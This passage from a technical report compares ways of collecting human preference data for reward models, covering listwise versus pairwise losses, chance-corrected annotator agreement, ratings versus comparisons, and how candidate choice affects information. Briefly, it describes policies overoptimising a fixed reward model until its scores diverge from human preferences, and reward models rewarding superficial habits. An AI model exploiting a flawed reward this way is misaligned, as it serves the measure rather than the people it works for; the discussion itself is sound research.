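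The model also implies that other candidates don't affect the balance between A and B. In the example, A is 2.72 times as likely as B to be chosen from the pair. Adding C and D lowers A's share from 73% to 64% and B's from 27% to 24%, but the ratio stays at 2.72. Economists call this the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, and people's choices often violate it. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed that consumers chose a product more often when the researchers added a clearly inferior version of it to the set. The same could happen if summary A of a post covers more but contains an error, while summary B is accurate but incomplete. Adding a third summary that is as accurate as B but even less complete might make B look thorough and win it votes from A. The Plackett–Luce model can't represent this effect because it only allows an extra candidate to take votes away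 from the others.

Near-duplicates are a bigger concern for language models, because several samples from one policy often say the same thing. Gérard Debreu raised the problem in 1960 as an objection to Luce's theory. Suppose half of the annotators prefer the approach taken in response A and half prefer the one in B, so A wins 50% of direct comparisons. Developers then add B′, which is B with a few words changed. The first group still puts A at the top. The second group puts A last, and everyone orders B and B′ by tossing a coin. These are the scores that each loss would produce with a large amount of such data:

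| Record and loss | A's score minus B's | Predicted chance that A beats B |
|---|---|---|
| Single choice, softmax | +0.69 | 67% |
| Ranking, Plackett–Luce | −0.25 | 44% |
| Ranking, split into pairs | 0 | 50% |

The single choice does worst because B and B′ split the votes of everyone who likes their approach. With two copies of B instead of one, the mistaken estimate would rise to 75%. If a policy gives three similar responses and one unusual one, asking only for the best of the four would therefore train the reward model to overrate the unusual one. The full likelihood slightly underrates A. When three scores are equal, finishing last lowers a candidate's score by more than finishing first raises it, and A finishes first and last equally often. Splitting the ranking into pairs gives the right answer because it fits how often A beats B, regardless of how many other candidates resemble B.

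Annotators may also take less care over the lower places. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, suggest that pairwise judgments are so popular partly because people find it hard to rank candidates with subtle differences. If an annotator chose the top candidate as the model describes and then ordered the others at random, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 would put B above D in only 60% of the rankings, although a careful comparison of the two would favour B 88% of the time. Training with either ranking loss would then underestimate the difference in quality between B and D. Splitting rankings into pairs gives the lower places a lot of influence, since 28 of the 36 pairs in a ranking of nine don't involve the winner.

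The Plackett–Luce loss makes this easy to fix. Each factor in the product is the probability of one choice, so a developer can keep the factors for the first two or three places and drop the rest. A developer can also fit scores to the first choices and the later choices separately. If the gaps between scores are much smaller for the later choices, the annotators were probably guessing towards the end. With the pairwise loss, a developer could get a similar effect by giving less weight to pairs from the bottom of the list.

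Annotators might also rank from the bottom up, rejecting the worst candidate first, and the Plackett–Luce formula gives different probabilities when applied in that direction. For candidates A, B and C with scores of 2, 0 and 0, the order A, B, C has a probability of 39% from the top down and 41% from the bottom up, a difference too small to worry about.

Circular preferences are a problem for both losses for rankings, so they are not a reason to prefer one to the other. Wang, Liu and Jin trace such preferences to Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments.

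These cases weaken the efficiency argument for the full likelihood. It gains 6% or 12% when the model is right, but near-duplicates alone can introduce a bias that more data will not remove. Splitting looks like the safer default for sets of four to nine responses from a single policy.

### Experiments on listwise and pairwise training

Katkuri and colleagues compared the two losses on the same kind of rankings, but a machine supplied the labels. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can interpret images, ranked pictures of a simulated robot arm by how much progress they showed on a task. A reward model learned from the rankings, and the robot's policy learned from the reward model. In each round of training, Luna ranked four groups of three, four or five pictures. The researchers trained some reward models with the Plackett–Luce loss and others with the pairs from each ranking, repeating every condition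 five times. The table shows how often the final policy succeeded, with Plackett–Luce first and pairs second:

| Task | Rankings of 3 | Rankings of 4 | Rankings of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 74% / 83% | 86% / 84% | 81% / 89% |
| Close a door | 40% / 44% | 48% / 52% | 54% / 47% |
| Press a button | 22% / 36% | 41% / 45% | 26% / 7% |

Pairs did better in six of the nine comparisons and Plackett–Luce in three. Katkuri and colleagues point to the largest difference, on pressing the button, where Plackett–Luce succeeded 26% of the time and pairs 7%, as a sign that keeping the ranking whole can help. Its p-value was 0.045 before correction for multiple tests and 0.405 after, so chance could easily explain it. None of the other differences was significant even before correction. With only five runs per condition and standard errors of up to 22 points, the experiment could have missed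 a large difference in either direction, let alone a 6% or 12% difference in efficiency. Katkuri and colleagues also tried a single ranking of three per round on the drawer task, where the policies succeeded 49% of the time with Plackett–Luce and 55% with pairs.

The theoretical work that Katkuri and colleagues review is similarly divided. Lee, Yi and Oh proved that longer rankings can reduce the number of samples needed under the Plackett–Luce model if the method chooses informative candidates. Yet in their experiments, splitting the same rankings into pairs ran faster and performed better. Xu and Kankanhalli found that when preferences are almost certain, a small change in one probability can greatly alter the Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models' predictions for other comparisons. They proved that Plackett–Luce is less sensitive to such changes.

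*MoPLEx* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for whole rankings on a different problem, finding groups of judgments that follow different criteria. The data were rankings of four responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of text responses also rated by an AI model, GPT-4. The method fits several Plackett–Luce models at once and assigns each ranking to the one that explains it best. It then predicts the six pairs in each ranking. Its accuracy was 15.2% higher in relative terms than that of three methods based on mixtures of Bradley–Terry models, which averaged about 59%, so the gain was roughly nine percentage points. It also assigned rankings to the right group 43.7% more often than those methods did.

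The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, since the three rival methods also differ from *MoPLEx* in other ways. There is still good reason to expect whole rankings to help with this task. If some judgments follow helpfulness and others honesty, the choice in a single pair often fits both criteria, but a ranking of four outputs is much less likely to fit both. Splitting the rankings into pairs and shuffling them discards the information about which judgments belong together. Developers who intend to train on pairs should therefore still store each ranking whole, with a label for the annotator who made it.

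## Which format gives more reliable data for the annotators' time

A ranking contains more information than a pairwise comparison only if people can rank consistently. Researchers usually judge consistency by the agreement rate, but the published rates come from different formats. An agreement rate of 60% is much weaker evidence of consistency on pairs, where random choices would agree 50% of the time, than on choices from four, where they would agree 25% of the time.

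### Correcting agreement for chance

Two people who answer at random agree on 50% of pairs and on 25% of choices from four. The usual correction takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most it could have been:

corrected agreement = (observed rate − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate)

The researchers in the project by Ziegler and colleagues agreed on about 60% of their choices from four, which gives (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.47. The researchers in the project by Stiennon and colleagues agreed on 73% of pairs, which gives (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46. The raw rates are 13 points apart, but the corrected rates are nearly identical. (This is kappa, on the assumption that a random annotator picks every option equally often.)

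If each annotator recognises the best candidate with probability q and otherwise guesses, two annotators both recognise it with probability q² and otherwise agree only by chance. Their chance-corrected agreement is then q², whatever the number of candidates, so 0.46 corresponds to each annotator recognising the best candidate 68% of the time.

The same annotators can get different rates of agreement, corrected for chance, from different formats, depending on how the candidates differ. Suppose two annotators choosing the best of four candidates always rule out the same two bad ones, then each pick at random between the other two. They agree 50% of the time, for a corrected rate of 0.33. If they saw only the two good candidates, their corrected rate would be zero.

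The match between the two projects is also partly luck. The standard errors are 4 or 5 points on the raw rates, or 0.07 to 0.08 after correction. The language models differed, and Ziegler and colleagues' figure covers story continuations as well as summaries. Stiennon and colleagues also left out comparisons in which either person was indifferent, which raises their rate. The figures give no sign that people who know the task well are less consistent with four candidates than with two, but they don't prove that the formats are equally reliable.

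If the corrected rates were equal, choosing from four responses would be the better use of annotators' time. In the guessing model, a choice from four gives about 0.82 bits and a pairwise comparison about 0.36. With the reading times assumed earlier, choosing from four gives 28% more information per hour when each response takes one minute to read, and 17% more when each takes five.

### Agreement among hired annotators

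Most preference data come from hired annotators, whose agreement varies much more:

| Project | Who agreed with whom | Format | Raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers, positive continuations | Choice from 4 | 62% | 0.49 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers, Reddit summaries | Choice from 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Annotators, positive continuations | Choice from 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
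| Ziegler and colleagues | Annotators, Reddit summaries | Choice from 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researcher and annotator, positive continuations | Choice from 4 | 44% | 0.25 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researcher and annotator, Reddit summaries | Choice from 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers | Pair | 73% | 0.46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researcher and annotator | Pair | 77% | 0.54 |
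| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators, training data | Pair | 72% | 0.44 |
| Bai and colleagues | Researcher and annotator | Pair | 63% | 0.26 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators who produced the training data | Ranking of 4 to 9 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | A separate group of annotators | Ranking of 4 to 9 | 77.3% | 0.55 |

The paper by Ziegler and colleagues reports its agreement figures inconsistently. The main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between the researchers and the hired annotators. The appendix, which describes the calculation and adds standard errors, gives the same figures as the agreement among the annotators, and gives 44% and 38% as the agreement between a researcher and an annotator. The appendix is more likely to be right. In either case, the hired annotators did far worse than the researchers.

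The choice from four alone does not explain the low agreement, because the researchers reached 0.48 in the same format. Ziegler and colleagues blame their quality control. They collected labels while the policy was training, which required a very fast turnaround. By the time the labelling company had identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have learned from that worker's answers. Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier project, switched to large batches, trained the annotators and gave them regular feedback. Their annotators agreed with the researchers at least as well as the researchers agreed with one another.

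High agreement also doesn't show that annotators are judging the right thing. On Reddit summaries, Ziegler and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another 46% of the time and with the researchers 38% of the time. A shared shortcut would explain this gap if many annotators were just checking for copied sentences, but the gap is only about one and a half standard errors.

The InstructGPT agreement rates are harder to interpret because those annotators ranked several responses at once. Ouyang and colleagues compare their rates with the summary project's 73%, which suggests that they split the rankings into pairs and counted how many pairs two people ordered the same way. Two random rankings agree on half their pairs on average, so chance agreement would again be 50%. The chance-corrected figure would then equal Kendall's tau, a standard measure of how similar two rankings are. Reaching 73%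 is easier on pairs from rankings than on separate comparisons of similar responses, because a ranking of nine includes easy pairs such as the best and the worst.

### Ratings and pairwise comparisons of the same responses

Studies that collect judgments of the same responses in two formats avoid most of these problems. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, took 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-trained model. Thirteen workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk scored responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw the pairs and chose the better response or called them equal, a task that the paper calls "ranking". Four workers judged every item. The researchers combined three workers' answers in each format and then checked whether the response with the higher rating was also the one that people preferred in the direct comparison:

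| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: response 1 | Comparison: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: response 1 | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: response 2 | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs, and Bansal and colleagues call the other 60% or so inconsistent. Most of the mismatches are mild, with one format producing a tie and the other a winner (45% of all pairs). The formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs. When both produced a winner, it was the same response 66% of the time.

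These figures don't isolate the effect of the format, because different people did the two tasks and people also disagree within one format. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement within the pairwise format by checking a fourth worker's choice against the majority of the other three, with half credit if only one side said "equal". The score was 62.7%. The same rule applied between the formats gives 40.6 + 45/2, or about 63%, so changing the format produced about as much disagreement as changing the person. The two scores aren't perfectly comparable, since a combined answer should be steadier than one worker's. But random answers with the same mix of options would score about 55%, so the results seem to show mainly that these workers were very noisy, and are much weaker evidence of a conflict between ratings and comparisons.

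Ratings and comparisons may still conflict. Bansal and colleagues asked workers to explain a few inconsistent cases. In one, workers comparing two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while workers rating the denser response alone marked it down for its density and for not following the instructions. People who see an alternative may notice different qualities, but a handful of explanations can't show how often this happens.

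Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same people use both formats. They recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course to judge 720 pairs from Anthropic's public preference data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Annotators rated each response on its own from 1 to 5. At a different time, they saw the pairs in a new order and chose the better response or neither. If they chose one, they also said whether it was a little or much better. Two people judged each item in each format.

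| Measure | Two people, ratings | Two people, comparisons | One person, ratings against comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same result, ties included | 54% | 59% | 60% |
| Opposite winners | 14% | 19% | 12% |
| Weighted kappa for the winner | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Weighted kappa for the scores | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Neither format is clearly more reliable. Comparisons produced the same result slightly more often, but they also produced more outright contradictions, and neither format had consistently higher kappas. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence for the common claim that preferences are easier to judge or less ambiguous than individual ratings. Of these studies, theirs tests that claim most directly on language-model responses, and its result goes against the reason early projects gave for collecting comparisons. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, though, so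 the study doesn't show how the formats would compare under detailed guidelines.

The agreement rate in these data also depends on how ties are treated. About 20% of the pairwise answers expressed no preference. Leaving out every pair in which either person had no preference, as Stiennon and colleagues did, would raise the rate from 59% to about 72%, the same as in the summary project.

Dsouza and Kovatchev suspect that the formats measure related but different things, because annotators agreed with themselves only moderately, about 60% of the time, when the format changed. To establish this, they would also need to know how often people agree with themselves when they repeat the same format. If that figure were also about 60%, the format would have no effect. They also found that most items that drew sharp disagreement in one format did not do so in the other. But this overlap would be low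 even if some items were ambiguous in both formats, since two annotators will often agree by chance on an item that divides people evenly.

Rating responses separately takes more of the annotators' time because they have to reread the prompt for each response. Separate ratings are also harder to check. Ziegler and colleagues dropped their scale from 1 to 10 partly because two good annotators could use it differently, with one scoring everything higher or spreading the scores more widely, so the scores had to be adjusted before they could be compared. When many scores fell on 7 or 8, a careless worker could also pass the quality filter by giving those numbers. Bansal and colleagues' human ratings had a similar problem, since about 80% were above the middle of the scale and a large share were 7, the top score.

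### Reward models trained on ratings and on preferences

What finally matters is the reward model that the data produce. Wang and colleagues built HelpSteer2-Preference to make this comparison fair, with ratings and preferences for the same prompts and responses. All their reward models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Those trained on ratings learned to predict the helpfulness score directly, by minimising the squared error, and those trained on preferences used versions of the Bradley–Terry loss. This table gives their percentage scores on RewardBench:

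| Training data | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Ratings first, then weighted preferences | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Ratings and strength-weighted preferences scored within 0.3 points of each other on RewardBench, a gap that could easily be chance with 2,985 items. Preferences without their strength did best on reasoning but worse on safety and on Chat-Hard, where the model has to separate a great response from a merely good one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded. But subtracting ratings to get preferences worked poorly in their early experiments, so a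 project that wants preferences should ask annotators for them directly.

Annotators rated both responses immediately before choosing between them, so the two kinds of label were not independent. The preferences correlate at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, which may be why the reward models performed so similarly. In a project that collected only preferences, annotators might choose less carefully.

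Combining ratings and comparisons did best, and it may not take much more time. Annotators who have read a prompt and two responses closely enough to compare them can quickly score each one. Ratings also record how good each response is, which comparisons do not. The model trained on ratings gives scores from about 0 to 4 with a fixed meaning, so a developer can discard every response below 3. Wang and colleagues' best Bradley–Terry model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, with no fixed meaning.

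Bansal and colleagues also trained reward models on each format, but with labels from an AI model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. They had Alpaca-7B generate 64 responses to each of 553 instructions, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and asked people to judge it against a response from an older OpenAI model. When people compared the two responses directly, Alpaca-7B won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people rated the responses separately, the gains over using no reward model were 5.0 points with the one trained on ratings and 4.3 with the one trained on comparisons.

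Bansal and colleagues take this as a sign that each evaluation format favours reward models trained on the same format. Comparisons led by 5.9 points in the pairwise evaluation, but ratings led by only 0.7 in the ratings evaluation, which is far too little to distinguish from chance with 553 instructions. The comparison training set was also larger (46,500 comparisons against 24,600 ratings) and cost four times as much to collect ($600 against $150). The result is a good reason to evaluate a policy in more than one format, but it doesn't show which format gives better training data for the same money.

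### Pairs and rankings in equal time

None of these studies tests pairwise comparison against ranking on the same language-model responses with equal annotator time. HelpSteer2-Preference and the two studies of ratings versus comparisons never showed annotators more than two responses together. The closest evidence is indirect. Gooding and colleagues saw agreement drop when people ranked several summaries, but the new interface may have caused this. Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested best–worst choices only against ratings, and only on single words and short phrases.

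Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could randomly assign annotators to compare pairs, choose from four responses or rank four, using responses to the same prompts, and record the time taken. They could then train one reward model on the data from each group's first hundred hours and test all the models on a separate set of pairs that many people had judged. The results would reflect everything the information counts leave out, such as fatigue, rereading and carelessness in ordering the lower places.

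A comparison of formats should also count the time spent on quality control. Ziegler and colleagues' figures for the number of human labels exclude test questions and discarded work. They say this hidden cost can easily exceed the cost of the labels in a short project. A format that makes careless work easy to spot could therefore be cheaper overall, even if each judgment takes longer.

### A second label or a new comparison

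In any format, annotators can spend additional time judging new candidates or rejudging ones that someone else has already judged. In Stiennon and colleagues' training data, a single annotator's choice matched a researcher's 72% of the time, and the most common choice among three annotators matched 77% of the time. The team still usually collected one label per pair.

The extra labels help more than a gain of 5 points suggests, because the researcher can be wrong too. Suppose every pair has a right answer, all pairs are equally hard and everyone makes mistakes independently. Annotators who agree with one another 72% of the time must then be right 83% of the time, and researchers who agree 73% of the time must be right 84% of the time. The majority of three annotators would be right 92% of the time but match a researcher's choice on only 79% of pairs, which is close to the 77% that Stiennon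 and colleagues observed.

Collecting one label per pair is still better under these assumptions. A label that is right 83% of the time gives about 0.35 bits, so one label on each of three pairs gives about 1.04 bits, while three labels on one pair give 0.69. Relabeling a pair saves no time, because each new annotator has to read the prompt and both responses from the beginning. New pairs therefore give about 50% more information per hour, and they cover more prompts.

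Wang and colleagues instead paid for three to five judgments of every pair. They argue that noisy labels can ruin a dataset. Llama-3-70B models trained on Anthropic's data, OpenAssistant or the original HelpSteer scored no more than 60% on RewardBench's Chat-Hard section, where guessing gives 50%. A model trained on the more carefully checked HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. But these datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so we can't attribute the gap to repeated labels alone.

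Projects need some repeated labels anyway, to identify careless annotators. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10 to 20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool, and Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their questions to five people. Repeated labels are also more useful in a test set, where a wrong label makes a good reward model look bad. To get a majority of three in less time, a project can ask a third person only when the first two disagree. At 72% agreement, this takes an average of 2.28 labels per pair instead of 3 and always gives the same result as asking all three.

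### Error and real disagreement

The calculation above assumes that every pair has a right answer. If people want different things, annotators can disagree without either being wrong, and a majority vote hides that disagreement.

Stiennon and colleagues have some evidence that many disagreements are mistakes or oversights. Their researchers agreed on 65% to 80% of pairs, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of the pairs they had discussed with each other. One person may have missed an error in a summary that the other could point out. However, discussion can also produce agreement because one person gives way, and these researchers had defined the task together. Members of the public might discuss for an hour whether a joke is offensive and still disagree.

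The agreement rate between annotators can't show whether they choose inconsistently or have different preferences. Two annotators agree 61% of the time if everyone wavers and picks response A 73% of the time, but also if 73 in 100 people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. To tell these cases apart, a project has to show the *same* person the same pair again after a delay. Wavering annotators would repeat their choice 61% of the time, and firm ones always would. A few hundred repeats would take little annotator time and would show whether the project should improve its instructions or accept that its annotators have different preferences.

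Ouyang and colleagues also tested for differences between annotators by dividing them into five groups, training reward models on four groups and testing them on the fifth. The models predicted preferences with 72.4% accuracy for annotators in the training groups and 69.6% for those in the held-out group. The small drop suggests that most of what the models learned was common to all the annotators. But OpenAI had hired these people partly because they agreed with its researchers, and about 40 contractors working from the same instructions can't represent everyone who uses a language model.

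Ziegler and colleagues warn that buying more labels and averaging them doesn't resolve all the practical problems of an ambiguous task. Ouyang and colleagues question whether the average preference is the right target. They suggest that if a text mainly affects a minority group, the judgments of annotators from that group might deserve more weight. Developers can weight labels this way only if they collect several for each such prompt and store each one separately with a record of who gave it.

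## How the source and similarity of candidates affect the labels

Agreement between annotators also depends on which responses they compare. Most will agree that a clear summary is better than a garbled one, but they may split evenly over two good summaries that differ in one detail. When developers choose where the candidates come from, they influence how hard the comparisons are and what a reward model can learn from them.

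### Agreement by source of the pair

In the summary project, Stiennon and colleagues report that agreement between annotators and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest pairs were two high-temperature summaries from a single policy already trained by reinforcement learning. The easiest pairs were a human-written summary and a high-temperature sample from a supervised model, which had only been trained to imitate human summaries.

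The annotators' skill and the difficulty of the pairs both change between those two figures, so the 20-point range can't show how much each one matters. The researchers' agreement with one another better isolates the effect of difficulty, because the researchers were skilled at judging both kinds of pair. They agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest. Corrected for chance, these rates are 0.30 and 0.60, so the source of the pairs alone can double how consistent people appear to be.

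An agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing what people compared. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time on pairs written by one supervised model, while the estimate for the whole training set was about 73%. Agreement may also fall as a policy improves, even if the annotators work as carefully as before. To check whether their annotators were changing, Stiennon and colleagues had them compare a supervised model's summary with a human-written one in most batches, and found that the rate at which each side won stayed roughly constant.

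The project mixed easy and hard pairs without a systematic plan. Adding up the label counts in the paper gives this breakdown of the final training data:

| Source of the two summaries | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A human and a model | 28,242 | 44% |
| The same policy | 26,831 | 41% |
| Two different policies | 9,636 | 15% |

The second row includes 8,665 pairs from a single reinforcement-learned policy, the hardest kind.

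Showing annotators only pairs in which one response is clearly better would raise agreement. But a reward model trained on a few thousand comparisons can probably predict those labels already, so adding another would change the model little.

### The most informative gap in quality

A simple model shows how far apart two candidates should be. Suppose that responses differ in a single feature, such as how many of a post's important points they cover, and that a response's score is a weight *w* times this feature. If A has *d* more of the feature than B, the gap in scores is *wd*, and under the Bradley–Terry model

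p = P(A beats B) = σ(wd)

The reward model has to learn *w* from people's choices. How much one choice can reveal depends on how sharply the log-probability of the result changes when *w* changes. That slope is d(1 − p) if A wins and −dp if B wins. Squaring the two slopes and averaging them by how often each result occurs gives

p × d²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × d²p² = d²p(1 − p)

Statisticians call this quantity the *Fisher information*, *I*. After *n* such comparisons, the standard error of the estimated weight is roughly 1/√(*nI*).

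The factor d² is larger for pairs that differ a lot, while p(1 − p) is larger for pairs whose result is uncertain. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) explains the second factor with a chess example, in which a game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about how good either player is.

With a weight of 1, the gap in scores equals *d*, and the formula gives these values:

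| Gap in scores | Better response wins | Information per comparison | Comparisons needed to match 100 at the best gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 | 748 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 223 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | 105 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 100 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.41 | 108 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 | 155 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 | 495 |

A comparison gives the most information when the scores differ by about 2.4 points, a gap at which people choose the better response 92% of the time. The best gap in scores is the same for any other weight. This pair is more lopsided than one might expect, since the result is most uncertain at 50%. Any gap between about 1.1 and 4.5 points gives at least half the maximum information.

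Careless errors make smaller gaps preferable. If annotators answer at random in 10% of cases, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the best gap falls to about 2 points, where the better response wins 84% of the time. A pair with a gap of 4 points loses more than three quarters of its information, because a win for the worse response is then most likely a careless error. A pair with a gap of half a point loses only about a fifth.

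### Why the gap in scores is not enough

Real responses differ in many ways at once, so two candidates can have equal scores without being similar. The two wedding-dress summaries, one fuller and one more accurate, split annotators almost evenly. Under the one-feature model, such a pair is worthless because the gap in scores is close to zero. In a model with separate weights for coverage and accuracy, though, the choice is very informative about how people weigh coverage against accuracy. Two summaries that differ only in a comma have the same gap in scores, but comparing them provides no information.

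Shen and colleagues use the version of the formula for many features, which replaces d² with a matrix built from all the feature differences between the two responses and keeps p(1 − p). A pair can then score well if its responses differ a lot in content but only a little in quality. Such pairs seem a better target for developers than any particular win rate.

The size of the gap also doesn't show which weight the reward model is learning. For example, a response that breaks off mid-sentence may be 2.4 points worse than a complete one, the ideal gap in the table, but the reward model would learn from this pair only to score truncated text lower.

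The formula also treats every comparison as requiring the same effort, but annotators may have to reread the post several times when one candidate covers more of it and the other is more accurate.

### Candidates from the current policy

A policy's outputs change during reinforcement learning. If people judged only the original model's responses, the reward model may soon have to score text unlike anything in its training data. Ziegler and colleagues call this a distributional shift.

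Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against one fixed reward model, letting some drift further from the starting model than others, and asked people to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. The summaries improved at first but got worse with more optimisation, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually, its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

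The team later collected 8,293 pairs of summaries from two policies trained against that reward model, and used them with all the earlier data to train the next reward model. The final smaller policy had moved about as far from its starting point as whichever of those two had moved further, and people still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones. The researchers had also improved their training settings and cleaned the data, so the new pairs may be only part of the reason.

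Ziegler and colleagues tested fresh data directly. In the *offline* condition, annotators judged only responses from the original model. In the *online* condition, a program kept sampling new candidates from the policy during training, sent them to annotators and retrained the reward model 19 times. It collected more labels early on, so that halfway through training it had three quarters of those beyond the initial batch. People then compared the two finished policies, which had used the same number of labels:

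| Task | Labels for each policy | Prompts on which the online policy won |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% or 71% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% |
| Positive continuations | 5,000 | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% |

The paper's introduction reports 71% for Reddit, but its table of results gives 64%, which is probably the safer number. Both figures favour fresh data for summaries, but there was no clear difference on the style tasks. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that style needs very little data because language models can learn to recognise positive text from a few examples.

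The advantage for summaries is less certain than it looks. Each figure covers 1,024 prompts, so the choice of prompts could shift it by only a few points, but two training runs can differ by much more. In the same evaluations, a Reddit policy trained on 60,000 labels lost to one trained on 30,000 labels on 60% of posts, which is hard to explain except as noise. The researchers' finding that the offline Reddit model often wrote inaccurate summaries does support the advantage.

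Developers can collect fresh labels in batches instead of continuously. Ziegler and colleagues recommended this after finding their continuous system hard to build, debug and monitor. Developers collect labels on one version of the policy, train a reward model, train the policy against it, and then sample the next batch from the new version. Meta's researchers followed a similar cycle for Llama 2, gathering new comparisons with the latest chat model before each round of tuning because a reward model's accuracy could drop quickly on unfamiliar kinds of response. Old labels remain useful, and Stiennon and colleagues trained each new reward model on all the labels they had collected so far.

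Sampling both candidates from the newest policy makes the data relevant, but a well-trained policy produces the pairs that people find hardest to judge, and many will be too close for a clear answer. When both summaries came from policies trained on human feedback, the summary project's reward models predicted the annotators' choices only 62% of the time.

### Ways to make candidates differ

Developers can sample the two responses from different sources, as Touvron and colleagues did for Llama 2 by using different variants of the model. They also varied the temperature. Responses from two variants can differ in what they include or how they approach a question, whereas raising the temperature of one model may change little besides the wording.

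Mixing sources can also lead the reward model to reward habits that merely identify the source. If one variant usually wins and also tends to open with a friendly remark, the reward model can reduce its loss by rewarding friendly openings. The problem is worse in comparisons with human-written text. In the summary project, 44% of the labels compared a human-written summary with a model-written one, so the reward model could reduce its loss by using any habit that distinguishes the two, even though it would score only the model's text during reinforcement learning. Pairs from a single policy avoid this problem because both candidates share the same habits.

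Stiennon and colleagues also drew candidates from older policies and from *best-of-N* selection. For best-of-N, they sampled between 8 and 512 summaries from a supervised model at temperature 0.7, and annotators compared the highest-scoring summary with a human-written one or one from another source. Selecting the best sample raises the quality of one candidate without training the policy further.

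Best-of-N selection also exposes the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model overrates summaries that repeat the title of the post, the top scorer out of 512 will often be one of these. Ordinary sampling would rarely produce such an extreme case. Annotators can then reject the summary before a policy learns to repeat titles.

A program can generate many responses and show annotators only a few. This takes more computation but no more of the annotators' time. If the responses' scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, two random responses differ by 1.1 points on average, while the best and worst of five differ by 2.3 points, close to the ideal gap. In the one-feature model, the average information per comparison rises from about 0.20 to 0.37. In practice, the program has to estimate which responses are best and worst, and the worst of five may be broken.

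*Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* makes this filtering a separate step between generating responses and asking people to judge them, and reports that it improves the data while reducing human work. However, a filter can hide errors. If a reward model wrongly gives short answers low scores and the filter removes them, annotators never see those answers and can't correct the mistake.

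### Selecting pairs by what the reward model doesn't know

Quality filters don't account for what the reward model has already learned. *Active selection* instead sends annotators the pairs whose labels should improve the current reward model most. Christiano and colleagues had earlier selected pairs on which several reward models disagreed, but this made the results worse on some tasks, as Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) note in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*. Recent studies use better estimates of uncertainty, but nearly all of them replace the annotator with an AI model.

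Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules, three of which bear directly on how large the quality gap within a pair should be. One chose the pairs that the reward model considered closest to 50–50, and another chose the pairs with the widest gap in predicted scores. The third, *D-optimal* selection, used the many-feature information formula to pick the batch of pairs that together gave the most information about all the weights, measured by the determinant of the information matrix. The determinant is close to zero if the pairs give no information about some feature, so a batch in which every pair differs only in length would score poorly, however informative each pair was about length.

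The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and one of three open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters generated ten responses to each. At each step, the program drew 500 prompts and could choose from the 45 possible pairs of responses to each one. AI reward models supplied both the labels and the ground truth for the tests. Learning to rank responses took fewer labels with D-optimal selection, or with a variant that took earlier labels into account, than with the other selection rules. Results with these two methods also varied less between runs.

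This supports moderate gaps over both extremes, but D-optimal selection also spreads its choices across many features, which could explain its success. A fourth rule in the study helps to separate the two effects, because it maximised the same kind of determinant without the factor p(1 − p) and so selected for variety regardless of how predictable the answer was. D-optimal selection beat this rule too, which suggests that avoiding lopsided pairs helped in its own right, at least for artificial annotators.

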